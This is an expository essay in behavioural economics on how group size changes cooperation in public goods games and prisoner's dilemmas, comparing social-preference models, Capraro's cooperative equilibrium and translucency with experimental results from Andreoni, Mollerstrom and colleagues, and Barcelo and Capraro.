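At s = 0.5, the others in a group count as the square root of their number. In a public goods group of four, the three others count as 1.73 people. Each gains 5 cents when a player gives up 5, so she needs an a of 1/1.73, or 0.58, to contribute. In a group of forty, the 39 others count as 6.2 people, and she needs 0.16. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 10 cents and gains her partner 30, which requires an a of 0.33. With eleven players in the dilemma, the ten others count as 3.16 people and gain 3 cents each. That makes 9.5 cents of counted benefit for a cost of 10, so a would have to be 1.05, and nobody who cares less about a single partner than about herself would cooperate.

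Inequity aversion gives a less regular pattern under the same scaling, because a defector's lead over each person never shrinks below the 10 cents he saved. At s = 0.5, the β needed for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is 0.25 for a pair, 0.29 for a group of four and 0.24 for a group of eleven, so cooperation would fall and then recover as groups grow. Inequity aversion predicts less cooperation among eleven players than between two only if s is above 0.51, whereas concern for others' payoffs predicts this for any s above zero.

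### What goes wrong at each extreme

Fehr and Schmidt divide by N − 1 because otherwise people who are nearly selfish in a pair could want to destroy their own money in a large group. Suppose a person in a group of forty is at least a dollar ahead of everyone else. If she burns a dollar, she narrows 39 gaps by a dollar each. If her leads were added up instead of averaged, she would burn the dollar whenever her β was above 1/39, or about 0.026.

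Several economists have proposed adding a concern for the total payoff to the Fehr-Schmidt model. This would make predicted cooperation rise with N in the public goods game and fall with N in the prisoner's dilemma. Engelmann (2012), in *How not to extend models of inequality aversion*, objected that the extra parameter is redundant when the number of players is fixed, and that the extended model makes implausible predictions when the number varies.

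A short calculation bears out both points. Add ε times the group's total payoff to a player's Fehr-Schmidt utility. The total equals N times her own payoff, plus the amounts by which others are ahead of her, minus the amounts by which others are behind. Collecting terms and dividing by 1 + εN gives back the Fehr-Schmidt formula with new weights:

$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha - \varepsilon(N-1)}{1+\varepsilon N}, \qquad \beta' = \frac{\beta + \varepsilon(N-1)}{1+\varepsilon N}.$$

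At any one group size, then, adding the surplus term has the same effect as changing α and β. But the equivalent weights, α′ and β′, depend on N. A person with α = 1, β = 0.6 and ε = 0.1 behaves in a group of four like someone with α = 0.5 and β = 0.64. In a group of forty she behaves like someone with α = −0.58 and β = 0.90, so she wants the people ahead of her to get further ahead. As N grows, α′ approaches −1 and β′ approaches 1 for anyone with a positive ε, however small. At those limits a player's utility is the average payoff of the others, so in a large enough group she would give up everything she has to raise each other person's payoff by a cent. The Charness-Rabin model has the same problem because it also includes a raw total.

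Averaging also has an awkward consequence. Ten cents put into the public good gives the other members 15 cents in total in a group of four and 195 cents in a group of forty. A person who averages values these gifts equally, although the second one helps thirteen times as many people at the same cost. The argument for adding is that the number of people helped ought to matter. Experiments on giving can be a cleaner test of whether it does matter to people than social dilemmas are, because a giver doesn't have to guess whether others will cooperate.

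### Giving to one person or to several

Andreoni (2007), in *Giving gifts to groups*, had 120 subjects each make 24 choices about dividing tokens between themselves and one to nine other people. In one choice, the subject had 60 tokens, each worth 20 cents to her if she kept it or 10 cents to each of two other people if she passed it on. Andreoni paid each subject for one choice drawn at random. Half of the subjects knew that their recipients might also be giving to them, and the other half knew that their recipients would not be. The two halves did not differ significantly in how much they gave.

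Some of these choices had the same budget and the same cost of raising each recipient's payoff, but different numbers of recipients. As in a public goods game with γ fixed, adding a recipient did not reduce what the others received. Across both halves of the sample, subjects passed 24.5 percent of their tokens when one person received a cent for each cent they gave up, and 34.1 percent when three people each did. In two similar comparisons at higher costs, subjects also gave more when there were more recipients. A person who only averaged the recipients' payoffs would have given the same amount regardless of how many there were.

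In other choices, more people shared the same total benefit, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When each cent given up produced a total of 3 cents for others, subjects passed 36.9 percent of their tokens with two recipients and 34.1 percent with three. When it produced 9 cents, they passed 40.5 percent with three recipients and 37.6 percent with nine. Subjects passed less with more recipients in both cases, as partial scaling predicts, but the differences are small enough that chance might explain them.

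To measure the scaling, Andreoni assumed that people value a gift of x to each of n recipients as much as a gift of $n^b x$ to one. The exponent b is 0 for someone who averages and 1 for someone who adds, so it equals 1 − s. For the sample as a whole, he estimated b at 0.68, significantly different from both 0 and 1. The average giver valued a dollar to each of two people about as much as $1.59 to one person.

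With an s of 0.32, the a needed in Barcelo and Capraro's public goods game would fall from 0.47 with four players to 0.08 with forty. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would rise from 0.33 with two players to 0.70 with eleven. The translation is rough, because Andreoni's fitted utility function has curved indifference curves, while the rule for a assumes straight ones.

Estimates for the average subject also miss a good deal of variation between people. Andreoni fitted a separate utility function to each of 109 subjects, after excluding 11 who were perfectly selfish. About 25 percent of the 109 averaged other people's payoffs, 17 percent added them up, and 58 percent fell in between.

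Andreoni's discussion of these estimates seems to conflict with them. He concluded that people spend less on a public good as the number of beneficiaries grows, and slightly more in total when a gift has to be split among more people. But he estimated that givers respond strongly to price, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.7 in absolute value. An elasticity above 1 means that people spend more on giving when its price falls. His estimates therefore imply that the share given to a public good rises from about 18 percent with one recipient to 39 percent with nine, and that spending on a split gift falls. The averages in his data fit the estimates rather than his conclusions.

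Robson and Bone (2018), in *Giving to Varying Numbers of Others*, ran a similar experiment in York with 84 participants and groups of two to twelve. On average, participants gave more in total as the group grew, but less to each recipient. Robson and Bone compared five utility functions, including a generalised form of Andreoni's, and no single function fitted every participant best.

### Large groups treated like small ones

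Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues (2014), in *Us and Them*, found that the weight people put on a group soon stops growing as the group gets larger, whereas a fixed exponent implies that it keeps growing. In their experiment, 383 Munich students each chose how many units of a good, from zero to ten, to provide to a receiver who had less money than everyone else. Each unit took one token from each payer in a group of 1, 3, 6 or 40, so its total cost rose with the size of the group.

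When the decider had nothing to gain, provision fell by about a third as the number of payers rose from one to three, then hardly changed. When each unit gave the receiver one token, deciders provided 3.32 units with six payers and 3.40 with forty. The pattern was the same in games where the decider also profited. In those games, with forty payers, the decider and the receiver gained about 5.7 tokens each on average, and the group as a whole lost 216.

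The results fit neither convention. People who added up the payers' losses would have provided much less with forty payers than with six, and people who averaged them would have provided as much with three payers as with one. Schumacher and colleagues explained the results with a weight on the payers as a group that rises with their number and then levels off. Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues (2016) described a second experiment in *Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off*. Provision again fell from one payer to four and then stayed level up to 32. They estimated that around 65 percent of people ignored group size in at least one of two kinds of decision.

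Andreoni's averages also suggest that giving levels off as the number of recipients grows. When each recipient got a cent for every cent given up, subjects passed 24.5 percent of their tokens with one recipient, 29.9 percent with two and 34.1 percent with three, but only 35.4 percent with four, 35.0 percent with five and 37.6 percent with nine. The budgets varied in size, so the comparison is rough.

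If concern for a group stops growing at about three or four people, the predictions are quite different from those of a fixed exponent. Cooperation in a public goods game would barely rise as the group grew from four players to forty, since a group of four already has three other members. That would fit the flat contributions that Wu and colleagues found at those sizes. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation would still fall, because each person's share of the benefit keeps shrinking. However, the evidence that concern levels off comes mostly from decisions to take money from people, and concern about helping a group may not work the same way as concern about harming one.

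### Whom people compare themselves with

So far, "the others" has meant all N − 1 other players. Fehr and Schmidt made that assumption for laboratory games but called the choice of reference group an empirical question. They expected it to depend on the social context, how close people are to one another and which people stand out.

Suppose that a member of a group of forty compares herself with only five of the others. If she averages and everyone else cooperates, the requirement for cooperating is unchanged, because a lone defector is equally far ahead of every other player. If she adds, the requirement becomes β ≥ h/5, which no longer depends on N in the public goods game but still rises with N in the prisoner's dilemma. With a reference group of constant size, the effect of group size therefore has the same direction as under averaging, whether she averages or adds. Partial scaling is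 equivalent to a reference group that grows more slowly than the actual group. With Andreoni's exponent, a person in a group of forty acts as if she counted about 12 of the 39 others.

When some people defect, a player's choice also depends on whom she compares herself with. At γ = 0.5, a player with α = 1 and β = 0.6 tolerates a free-rider share of up to 6.25 percent. One free rider among 39 others is about 2.6 percent, well below that limit. If she compares herself only with him and four cooperators, his share is 20 percent and she stops contributing.

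*Preferences for Giving Versus Preferences for Redistribution* (Mollerstrom, Strulov-Shlain and Taubinsky, 2021) showed how easily the reference group can change. The study recruited 1,600 people online and put them in groups of 4 or 200, half of them "rich" with 350 cents and half "poor" with 10. Each participant decided what to do if she turned out to be rich, at costs to her of 80, 100 and 120 cents. The table pools the three costs and covers the 1,307 people who understood the instructions and answered consistently.

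| Decision | Share in favour, groups of 4 | Share in favour, groups of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Give 100 cents, split among all the poor | 33.4% | 15.1% |
| Give 100 cents to a random poor player | 43.1% | 34.4% |
| Give 100 cents to "your paired B player" | 50.6% | 48.7% |
| Vote for all the rich to pay and all the poor to get 100 cents | 50.9% | 48.9% |

The first decision resembles the prisoner's dilemma, with a constant total shared among more people as the group grows. Someone who adds up other people's payoffs would not care how many people shared the total, yet giving fell by more than half. Averaging cannot explain the result either. In a group of 200, the gift raises the others' average payoff by half a cent, so a giver who paid 80 cents for it would have to value that average about 160 times as much as her own money, and fifteen percent still gave.

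The vote results are stronger evidence against adding up payoffs than against averaging them. Suppose the price is 80 cents. If the vote passes, the other players in a group of four gain 120 cents between them, after subtracting what the other rich player pays. In a group of 200 they gain 2,080 cents. A person who adds up payoffs would need a w of 0.67 to vote yes in the small group and only 0.04 in the large one, but overall support did not rise. Mollerstrom and colleagues concluded that people place the same value on a change in how money is distributed across a group, whatever the group's size.

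They also treated the vote as evidence against the Fehr-Schmidt model. When a person's own payoff is included in the distribution, dividing by N − 1 leaves a factor of N/(N−1). They said this factor increases with group size and inferred that the model predicts more votes for redistribution in larger groups. The factor actually decreases, from 1.33 in a group of four to about 1.01 in a group of 200, so the model predicts fewer.

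The second and third decisions have the same monetary payoffs and differ only in wording. The change in wording raised giving from 34.4 to 48.7 percent in groups of 200, and it removed the effect of group size. Mollerstrom and colleagues think the word "paired" led people to see themselves as part of a group of two.

The Fehr-Schmidt model's predictions depend heavily on whom people compare themselves with. In a pair, giving 100 cents at a cost of 80 closes the gap by 180, so a person gives if her β is at least 0.44. At a cost of 120, her β must be at least 0.55. The 40 percent of the assumed population with β = 0.6 would therefore give at all three prices, not far from the half who did. If the same people compared themselves with all three others in a group of four, none of them would give at any of these prices. Giving would reduce the average gap too little and might leave the giver behind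 the other rich player.

In a social dilemma among forty anonymous players, no one stands out as a partner, which favours treating the whole group as the reference group. But if two words in the instructions can shrink a player's reference group from 200 people to a pair, the number of people a player has in mind may differ from the N that the experimenter sets. A model's group-size prediction depends on the number the player has in mind.

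## The cooperative equilibrium and its predictions for group size

Fehr and Schmidt, like Charness and Rabin, explain cooperation by assuming that players care about other people's payoffs. In Capraro's cooperative equilibrium, players care only about their own money, but they reason differently. They forecast what they would earn if the whole group acted as one coalition, allowing for the chance that someone breaks away, and cooperate just enough for everyone to earn that forecast. In a public goods game with γ fixed, the predicted contribution rises with group size towards a ceiling. In the prisoner's dilemma with b = 3c, predicted cooperation drops from 50 percent in a pair to zero in a group of four.

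### The idea with two players

People cooperate in one-shot games with no threat or reward, and how often they do so depends on the payoffs. From these findings, Capraro (2013) concluded in *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* that a theory should be able to compute the average rate of cooperation, at least roughly, from the payoffs alone.

Capraro's main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 15 cents if both cooperate and 5 cents if both defect. A lone defector gets 20 cents and a lone cooperator nothing. If the players follow their private interests, both defect and get 5 cents. If they act as a coalition, each gets 15 cents, but either might leave. A player who leaves alone gains 5 cents, which Capraro calls the incentive. If the other player also leaves, both get 5 cents, so the risk is a loss of 10 cents compared with mutual cooperation. Capraro takes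 the probability that a player leaves to be the incentive divided by the sum of the incentive and the risk, here 5/15. A player who stays then gets 15 cents with probability 2/3 and nothing with probability 1/3, so her forecast is 10 cents.

Since 10 is more than 5, the players adopt the coalition's forecast as a minimum. They consider only pairs of strategies that give each of them at least 10 cents on average, and the cooperative equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium of this restricted game. In this equilibrium, each player cooperates with probability 1/2. Both then average exactly 10 cents, and if either cooperated any less, the other would average less than 10 cents.

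In the experiment that used these payoffs, 58 percent cooperated under one presentation of the game and 65 percent under another. In a second dilemma the model predicts 25 percent cooperation, and the observed rates were 37 percent in a laboratory and 47 percent online. Capraro also applied the model to the traveller's dilemma, in which two people each claim between 180 and 300 for lost luggage. Both receive the lower claim, but whoever made it also gets a bonus, and the other person loses the same amount. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 180. With a bonus of 5, the cooperative equilibrium is between 296 and 297, and subjects claimed 295 on average. With a bonus of 180, it is the same as the Nash equilibrium, which about 80 percent of subjects played.

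These are respectable results for a formula that Capraro did not fit to the data, although it underestimated cooperation in both dilemmas.

### The definition for N players

Barcelo and Capraro extended the model to larger groups by comparing players who all act for themselves with players who all act as a single coalition. When players act for themselves, everyone defects and nobody gains by changing, so each player's forecast payoff is her endowment. Calculating the coalition's forecast takes four steps.

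The first is the incentive to leave. A player who defects while everyone else cooperates saves the net cost κ.

The second is the loss she risks. If the others defect too, she loses what full cooperation would have added to her endowment, which is (N−1)m − κ. This equals γN − 1 per unit of endowment in the public goods game and b − c in the prisoner's dilemma.

The third is the probability τ that a given player leaves, which is again the incentive divided by the sum of the two:

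$$\tau = \frac{\kappa}{(N-1)m}.$$

This is also the weight w a person needs to cooperate in the one-parameter version of the Charness-Rabin model. Both models use the ratio of the private cost of cooperating to the total benefit to others. The cooperative equilibrium uses this ratio as the chance of defection, while the Charness-Rabin model compares it with a person's altruism.

The fourth is the forecast itself. Barcelo and Capraro assume that players leave independently, so the probability that all N−1 others stay is

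$$r = (1-\tau)^{N-1}.$$

If they all stay, a cooperator gains (N−1)m − κ. If even one leaves, the forecast assigns the cooperator the worst possible outcome, in which she cooperates alone and loses κ. The weighted average of the two is a forecast gain of r(N−1)m − κ.

If this is positive, the players restrict the game to outcomes that give everyone at least the forecast. When everyone cooperates at the same rate z, each gains z times what full cooperation would bring, so the equilibrium is the z that just meets the forecast:

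$$z = \frac{r(N-1)m - \kappa}{(N-1)m - \kappa} = \frac{r-\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

If r is no larger than τ, nobody cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, z is the probability that each player cooperates, and in the public goods game it is the fraction of the endowment that each player contributes. Barcelo and Capraro state the results for the two games separately, in Theorems 1 and 2, but both reduce to this formula.

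The prediction depends heavily on this restriction. In the original game, a player who contributes z of her endowment could still earn more by contributing nothing, and she is free to do so. Capraro describes the forecast as a "tacit binding" between players, who are supposed to know that everyone reasons in the same way. Anyone who doubts that selfish players would honour such an agreement has reason to doubt the solution concept, however well it predicts.

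The restriction also does not always select a single outcome. In a public goods group of five with γ = 0.5, the forecast is 11.3 cents, which everyone earns if each contributes 0.89 cents. But if one player keeps all her money and the other four contribute 1.33 cents each, the four earn 11.3 cents and the free rider earns 12.7. None of the four can cut her contribution without pushing the other three below the forecast, so this is also an equilibrium of the restricted game. Barcelo and Capraro call their equilibria unique, but for groups of three or more this is true only if everyone behaves alike.

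### Why the two predictions have opposite signs

Substituting each game's payoffs into the formula for τ gives

$$\tau_{\text{public goods}} = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma(N-1)}, \qquad \tau_{\text{prisoner's dilemma}} = \frac{c}{b}.$$

In the public goods game, each player is less likely to leave as the group grows, because a larger group has more to lose. This exactly offsets the increase in the number of players, so the average number who leave among the N−1 others is (1−γ)/γ at any group size. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player is equally likely to leave whatever the group size, so the average number who leave is (N−1)c/b, which grows without limit as N increases.

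In a public goods game where each player has 10 cents and γ = 0.5, on average one of the other players abandons full cooperation, at any N. In a group of four, the probability that nobody does is 30 percent. Full cooperation pays each player 20 cents and contributing alone pays 5, so the forecast is 9.4 cents. That is less than the 10 cents each player has when nobody contributes, so the predicted contribution is zero. In a group of forty, the probability that nobody abandons full cooperation is only slightly higher, at 36 percent, but full cooperation pays 200 cents. The forecast is 75.8 cents, and each player has to contribute 3.46 cents for everyone to earn that much. Most of the predicted increase comes from the larger payoff to full cooperation, since a failed attempt costs a lone contributor 5 cents in either group.

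In the prisoner's dilemma with b = 3c, the payoff from full cooperation is the same at every group size, but the probability that nobody abandons cooperation falls from 67 percent in a pair to 44 percent in a group of three, 30 percent in a group of four and under 2 percent in a group of eleven. With the usual 10-cent endowment, the forecast payoff falls from 20 cents in a pair to 13.3 cents in a group of three and 8.9 cents in a group of four, which is less than the 10 cents each player earns if everyone defects.

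The table shows the predicted rate z for two values of γ and two ratios of benefit to cost.

| N | Public goods, γ = 0.5 | Public goods, γ = 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma, b = 3c | Prisoner's dilemma, b = 10c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | not a dilemma | 50% | 50% | 89% |
| 3 | 0 | 63% | 17% | 79% |
| 4 | 0 | 67% | 0 | 70% |
| 5 | 9% | 68% | 0 | 62% |
| 11 | 28% | 70% | 0 | 28% |
| 40 | 35% | 71% | 0 | 0 |
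| very large | 37% | 72% | 0 | 0 |

The ceiling in the public goods game follows from the constant average number of leavers. As N grows, r approaches

$$e^{-(1-\gamma)/\gamma},$$

and τ approaches zero, so z approaches the same limit. At γ = 0.25 the ceiling is only 5 percent, and the model predicts no contributions at all in groups of fewer than 66. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation reaches zero at some group size however large b is. With b = 10c it does so at 23 players, and with b at 2c or less even a pair defects.

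The Charness-Rabin model with δ below 1 has no such cut-off, and in the Fehr-Schmidt model it differs from person to person.

The published proof that contributions rise with N contains a slip. Barcelo and Capraro treat N as continuous, write v for the forecast payoff with the endowment set to 1, and need to show that z = (v−1)/(γN−1) has a positive slope. The slope has the same sign as

$$v'(\gamma N-1) - \gamma(v-1).$$

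Because r rises with N, v′ is greater than γr. Putting γr in its place gives γ(γNr − r − v + 1), but the printed line leaves out the −r and arrives at γ(1 − γ(1−r)). With the missing term restored, the lower bound becomes

$$\gamma(1-\gamma)(1-r).$$

This is smaller than the printed bound but still positive, since γ and r are both below 1. The theorem still holds, except that contributions stay at zero until the group is large enough for r to exceed τ.

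For this model, the formula also gives how fast the multiplier M = γN must grow with N for larger groups to cooperate more, a question Barcelo and Capraro left open. The average number of leavers is N/M − 1. If M grows more slowly than in proportion to N, that number increases without limit and cooperation eventually falls to zero. For example, if M grows as the square root of N, from 2 with four players to 6.3 with forty, predicted cooperation is zero at both sizes. The long-run effect of group size therefore changes sign only when M grows in proportion to N. If the benefit grows in proportion for a while and then levels off, predicted cooperation peaks at an intermediate size.

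### Independent departures and total collapse

Two of the assumptions behind r have no effect in two-player games, because each player has only one other person to consider. Capraro's evidence from such games therefore cannot support these assumptions, but the prediction for larger prisoner's dilemmas depends on both.

Capraro defends the assumption of independent departures on the ground that anonymous players cannot influence one another. That is true of what players do, but the forecast describes what a player believes. Someone who is unsure whether she has landed among cooperative or selfish people should expect departures to go together, because one would be a sign that others are likely. In the extreme case, either everybody else leaves or nobody does, and r is 1 − τ at every group size. The predicted rate becomes

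$$z = \frac{1-2\tau}{1-\tau},$$

which in the prisoner's dilemma with b = 3c is 50 percent for a pair, for a group of eleven and for any other group.

The other assumption is that a single departure reduces a contributor's payoff as much as if everyone else had left. If one player out of forty keeps her money, each contributor still gets 195 cents instead of 200, but the forecast assigns a contributor only 5 cents, the payoff if all thirty-nine others had left. If the forecast instead used the actual payoff for each possible number of departures, a cooperator's average loss from departures would be (N−1)mτ, which equals κ, and the predicted rate would again be (1−2τ)/(1−τ). Dropping either assumption removes the predicted decline in the prisoner's dilemma.

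This alternative is close to a definition in Capraro's earlier working paper on games in general, *A solution concept for games with altruism and cooperation* (2013), which computes the payoff when a set of players leaves by assuming that everyone else stays. Applied to the N-person prisoner's dilemma, that definition predicts no effect of group size. The working paper also states that cooperation in the public goods game first falls and then rises as players join, a pattern that neither formula produces when γ is fixed. Extending the theory from two players to many evidently involved choices that the two-player version had not settled.

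Real players might still be this pessimistic. In a group of eleven, they may well think "someone is bound to spoil it" without working out how much one defector would cost them. But this is a psychological claim about how people forecast, and experimenters could test it by asking players what they expect to earn.

### How free of parameters the model is

Barcelo and Capraro stress that their model predicts both effects without any free parameter, whereas the full Charness-Rabin model needs two. This is correct in the narrow sense that the cooperative equilibrium makes a single prediction for each game, which data can contradict, without estimating anything first. Inequity aversion and social-welfare preferences predict a rate of cooperation only after a researcher specifies a distribution of weights.

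Capraro wrote that there are "certainly many ways" to compare incentive and risk, and that he had picked one that seemed natural. Squaring both quantities before comparing them would be about as natural, since the probability would still rise with the incentive and fall with the risk. The table compares the published formulas with the squared version and with the forecast that counts the actual number of leavers.

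| Version of the model | Public goods, N = 4 | Public goods, N = 40 | Prisoner's dilemma, N = 2 | Prisoner's dilemma, N = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0 | 35% | 50% | 0 |
| Incentive and risk squared | 27% | 97% | 70% | 0 |
| Actual number of leavers | 50% | 97% | 50% | 50% |

Squaring preserves the direction of both effects but changes most of the numbers. The directions are therefore more robust predictions than the sizes, and a good quantitative fit would partly reflect the choice of formula. The 2015 experiments test how well the published numbers fit.

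Because the model has no free parameters, it also predicts the same behaviour for everyone. In a public goods game with forty players, it predicts that each player will contribute 3.46 of her 10 cents. Capraro and Halpern (2014) point out in *Translucent Players* that actual contributions cluster at nothing, half and everything. Capraro intended the model to predict only averages, and hoped that later versions would add factors such as age, culture and family history to predict individual behaviour. Barcelo and Capraro suggested a version in which players make computational mistakes, with one parameter for how many they make. Either change would add free parameters to the model.

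### Whether one cause explains both effects

Barcelo and Capraro also claim that the cooperative equilibrium explains both effects by a single cause, the tendency to maximise total welfare, while the Charness-Rabin model needs two. But the one-parameter version of the Charness-Rabin model includes only concern for total welfare, and it predicts no group-size effect in the prisoner's dilemma. The cooperative equilibrium starts from the same ratio, κ/((N−1)m), which does not depend on N in that game. It predicts a decline in cooperation only because it raises 1 − τ to the power N − 1 to account for the fear that at least one of many people will defect.

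In the cooperative equilibrium, the coalition aims for the outcome with the highest total payoff. Whether cooperation rises or falls with group size N then depends on how N changes the gain from cooperating and the risk that others defect. In the public goods game the gain grows while the risk stays about the same, so predicted cooperation rises. In the prisoner's dilemma the gain stays the same while the risk grows, so predicted cooperation falls. The model is economical in deriving both predictions from one procedure, but that procedure combines two forces, much as the Charness-Rabin model does.

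### Which games the definition covers

The N-player definition applies only to games that Barcelo and Capraro call highly symmetric. All players must have the same options and face the same payoffs, and the game must have exactly one Nash equilibrium and exactly one outcome that maximises the total, both of them symmetric. Without these conditions, players could disagree about the forecast, or the incentive to leave might be measured from several different outcomes. The definition therefore excludes the volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer is enough to secure a benefit for everybody, and public goods games in which some players value the good more than others. The social preference models apply to such games without modification.

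Bertrand competition does qualify. In this game N sellers each name a price between a floor L and a maximum H, and the seller with the lowest price gets that price, or shares it if there is a tie. Selfish sellers undercut one another down to the floor. In the cooperative equilibrium they charge

$$H\left(\frac{H}{(H-1)N}\right)^{N-1},$$

or the floor if that is higher. With H at 100, the price is 50.5 for two sellers and 11.3 for three, and for four it would be 1.6, which is below the lowest floor the game allows. Barcelo and Capraro note that four sellers have been enough to destroy cooperation in experiments, though in those experiments the sellers played repeatedly.

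In the same game, experiments have found that raising the floor, L, lowers cooperation. Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that the cooperative equilibrium does not predict this. Its formula for the price doesn't contain L, so the floor has no effect on the prediction unless the predicted price falls below it.

### A different concept with the same name

Another solution concept shares the name. Rong and Halpern (2014), in *Cooperative Equilibrium*, define a perfect cooperative equilibrium as an outcome in which each player does at least as well as she could if the others responded in their own best interest. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, the other player's best response is always to defect, so the most a player could get against that response is 1. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give each player at least 1, so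 both are perfect cooperative equilibria, as are some mixtures.

Among them, Rong and Halpern choose the outcome that beats the standard by the largest margin for every player at once. They call this a max-perfect cooperative equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is mutual cooperation. They use the name "cooperative equilibrium" only for a third variant, defined only for two players, which also allows the other player to punish a deviation at a cost to himself.

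For more than two players, Rong and Halpern assume that once one player has fixed her strategy, the others reach a Nash equilibrium among themselves. In the public goods game and the N-person prisoner's dilemma, the others all defect whatever she does, so the most she can get is the payoff from universal defection. Every outcome that leaves nobody worse off than under universal defection is a perfect cooperative equilibrium, and full cooperation has the largest margin over it. This holds for every N, every γ between 1/N and 1, and every b greater than c.

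Rong and Halpern's concept predicts no effect of group size in either game. Capraro criticised it as too rigid because it predicts that people always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, when only some of them do. The two concepts differ mainly in how they treat the danger of defection. Capraro's players weigh it by its probability and cooperate part of the time, whereas Rong and Halpern use it only to set the payoff that an agreement must beat.

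### Players who think others can see through them

Capraro and Halpern later proposed a different explanation, in which players are translucent. Standard game theory assumes that if a player changes her mind, nobody else's choice changes. A translucent player believes that if she intended to cooperate but switched to defecting, others might notice and defect in response. This explanation requires neither coalitions nor concern for others.

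Players in an anonymous online experiment cannot detect one another's intentions. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people carry over the belief that others can detect their intentions from daily life, where faces and habits do reveal them. The conference version of *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) cites findings by Gilovich and colleagues that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. It also cites studies in which pictures of watching eyes made people contribute more to public goods and litter less.

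Suppose a player expects each of the others to cooperate with probability q, and believes that each would detect a change of mind with probability d. (Capraro and Halpern write α for d and β for q, letters that already have other meanings here.) By defecting she saves κ, but she expects dq(N−1) cooperators to notice and defect, and each of them costs her m. She cooperates if

$$dq(N-1)m \geq \kappa, \quad \text{or} \quad dq \geq \tau.$$

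The same ratio appears in the translucency model. In the public goods game at γ = 0.5, a player who expects 70 percent of the others to cooperate needs d to be at least 0.48 in a group of four, but only 0.037 in a group of forty. The model therefore predicts that contributions rise steeply with group size. Capraro and Halpern prove this result for any N, but they treat the prisoner's dilemma only for pairs, where the condition is dqb ≥ c. With N players, each cooperator who notices withdraws b/(N−1), and N cancels, so the condition is still dqb ≥ c. Like the one-parameter Charness-Rabin model, translucency thus predicts more cooperation in larger public goods games and no change with group size in the prisoner's dilemma.

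Capraro and Halpern say that, of the approaches they know, only theirs and the full Charness-Rabin model clearly account for all the experimental regularities they list. Their model does predict two regularities on the list, that larger groups contribute more to public goods and cooperate less in Bertrand competition. It also predicts a third, the effect of the price floor, which the cooperative equilibrium misses. In Bertrand competition with price floor L, cooperating cannot be rational for a translucent player if q^(N − 1) is below L/H. With q at 0.7 and H at 100, that rules out cooperation among twelve or more sellers when the floor is 2, and among eight or more when it is 10. Their model does not account for the decline in cooperation in larger prisoner's dilemmas that Barcelo and Capraro had reported, but the list omits it.

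Their model could fit the decline if d depended on N. The condition above assumes that a player thinks each stranger is equally likely to see through her whether there are three or thirty-nine. If she instead expects a fixed number of people to notice, regardless of group size, d is proportional to 1/(N−1). The public goods condition then no longer depends on N, and the prisoner's dilemma condition becomes harder to meet as N rises. If d falls more slowly than that, contributions rise with N and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma falls. This is the same choice between adding and averaging, applied to the chance of detection instead of concern for others.

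The strongest evidence for translucency is that people defect more often when they know the other player's choice. In experiments by Shafir and Tversky, 63 percent of people defected in a prisoner's dilemma when they did not know what the other player had done, and 90 percent when they did. A translucent player would do the same, because nothing she reveals can change a choice the other player has already made. However, the model predicts that everyone who knows the other's choice will defect, and 38 percent of the second movers in Blanco and colleagues' experiment cooperated. Capraro and Halpern could explain this cooperation with their broader suggestion that people also worry about what their social circle would think, but that explanation again relies on a concern beyond money.

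Capraro and Halpern also define an equilibrium in which players have correct beliefs about how often others cooperate. For public goods, the printed condition is dqγ ≥ 1 − γ, where q is the others' average rate of cooperation. It omits the factor N − 1 that appears in their proposition about individual players, so it does not depend on group size. With that factor restored, the condition again gets easier to meet as the group grows.

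Nobody had measured d when Capraro and Halpern wrote, and they called measuring it the most important next experiment. Measuring it in groups of different sizes would also show whether people believe a group sees through them as easily as a single partner does.

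## The 2015 experiments that compared the models

Barcelo and Capraro ran one experiment on the public goods game and one on the prisoner's dilemma, with different people in small and large groups. People in larger groups contributed more to the public good but cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma. Of the models they compared, only the full Charness-Rabin model and the cooperative equilibrium predict both changes. However, the decline in the prisoner's dilemma was barely significant, and a later experiment on a very similar public goods game found no effect of group size.

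### Recruitment and instructions

Earlier one-shot experiments on the N-person prisoner's dilemma changed b or c along with the number of players, so their results could not show which change affected cooperation. Barcelo and Capraro kept b and c fixed. They also had each person play only once, since repeated play gives people reasons to cooperate that are unrelated to group size.

They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Each participant received 30 cents plus their earnings from the game. To filter out careless workers, they had everyone type out a short passage about the geography of Morocco in reverse order before seeing the game, according to an early version of the paper, *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2014).

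Participants were then randomly assigned to one of four conditions: a public goods game with 4 or 40 players, or a prisoner's dilemma with 2 or 11. In the public goods game, they read the payoff rule and three examples showing what they would earn if everyone contributed everything, if they alone kept their money, and if nobody contributed. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, they saw the payoffs for all four combinations of choices. The instructions for the larger groups differed only where the group size required it.

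Next came four comprehension questions:

1. Which choice should you make to maximise your own gain?
2. Which choice should you make to maximise the other participants' gains?
3. Which choice should the other participants make to maximise their own gains?
4. Which choice should the other participants make to maximise your gain?

The correct answers were keep, give, keep and give. The survey ended for anyone who answered any of them wrong. Those who passed made their decision, then gave their age, gender, education and the reason for their choice.

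Barcelo and Capraro chose the group sizes to suit the cooperative equilibrium's predictions that cooperation would rise weakly with group size in the public goods game and fall steeply in the prisoner's dilemma. They could not control how many people would pass the questions, so they assembled the groups afterwards. In the forty-player condition, 66 people passed. Barcelo and Capraro drew two groups of forty at random and paid anyone who was in both for one of the two, chosen at random. The 66 decisions are still independent observations, because nobody saw anyone else's choice before deciding.

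### The results

| Condition | Participants | Average share of the 10 cents given | Gave nothing | Gave everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 players | 62 | 39% | 48% | 31% |
| Public goods, 40 players | 66 | 69% | 21% | 61% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 2 players | 75 | 41% | 59% | 41% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 11 players | 78 | 26% | 74% | 26% |

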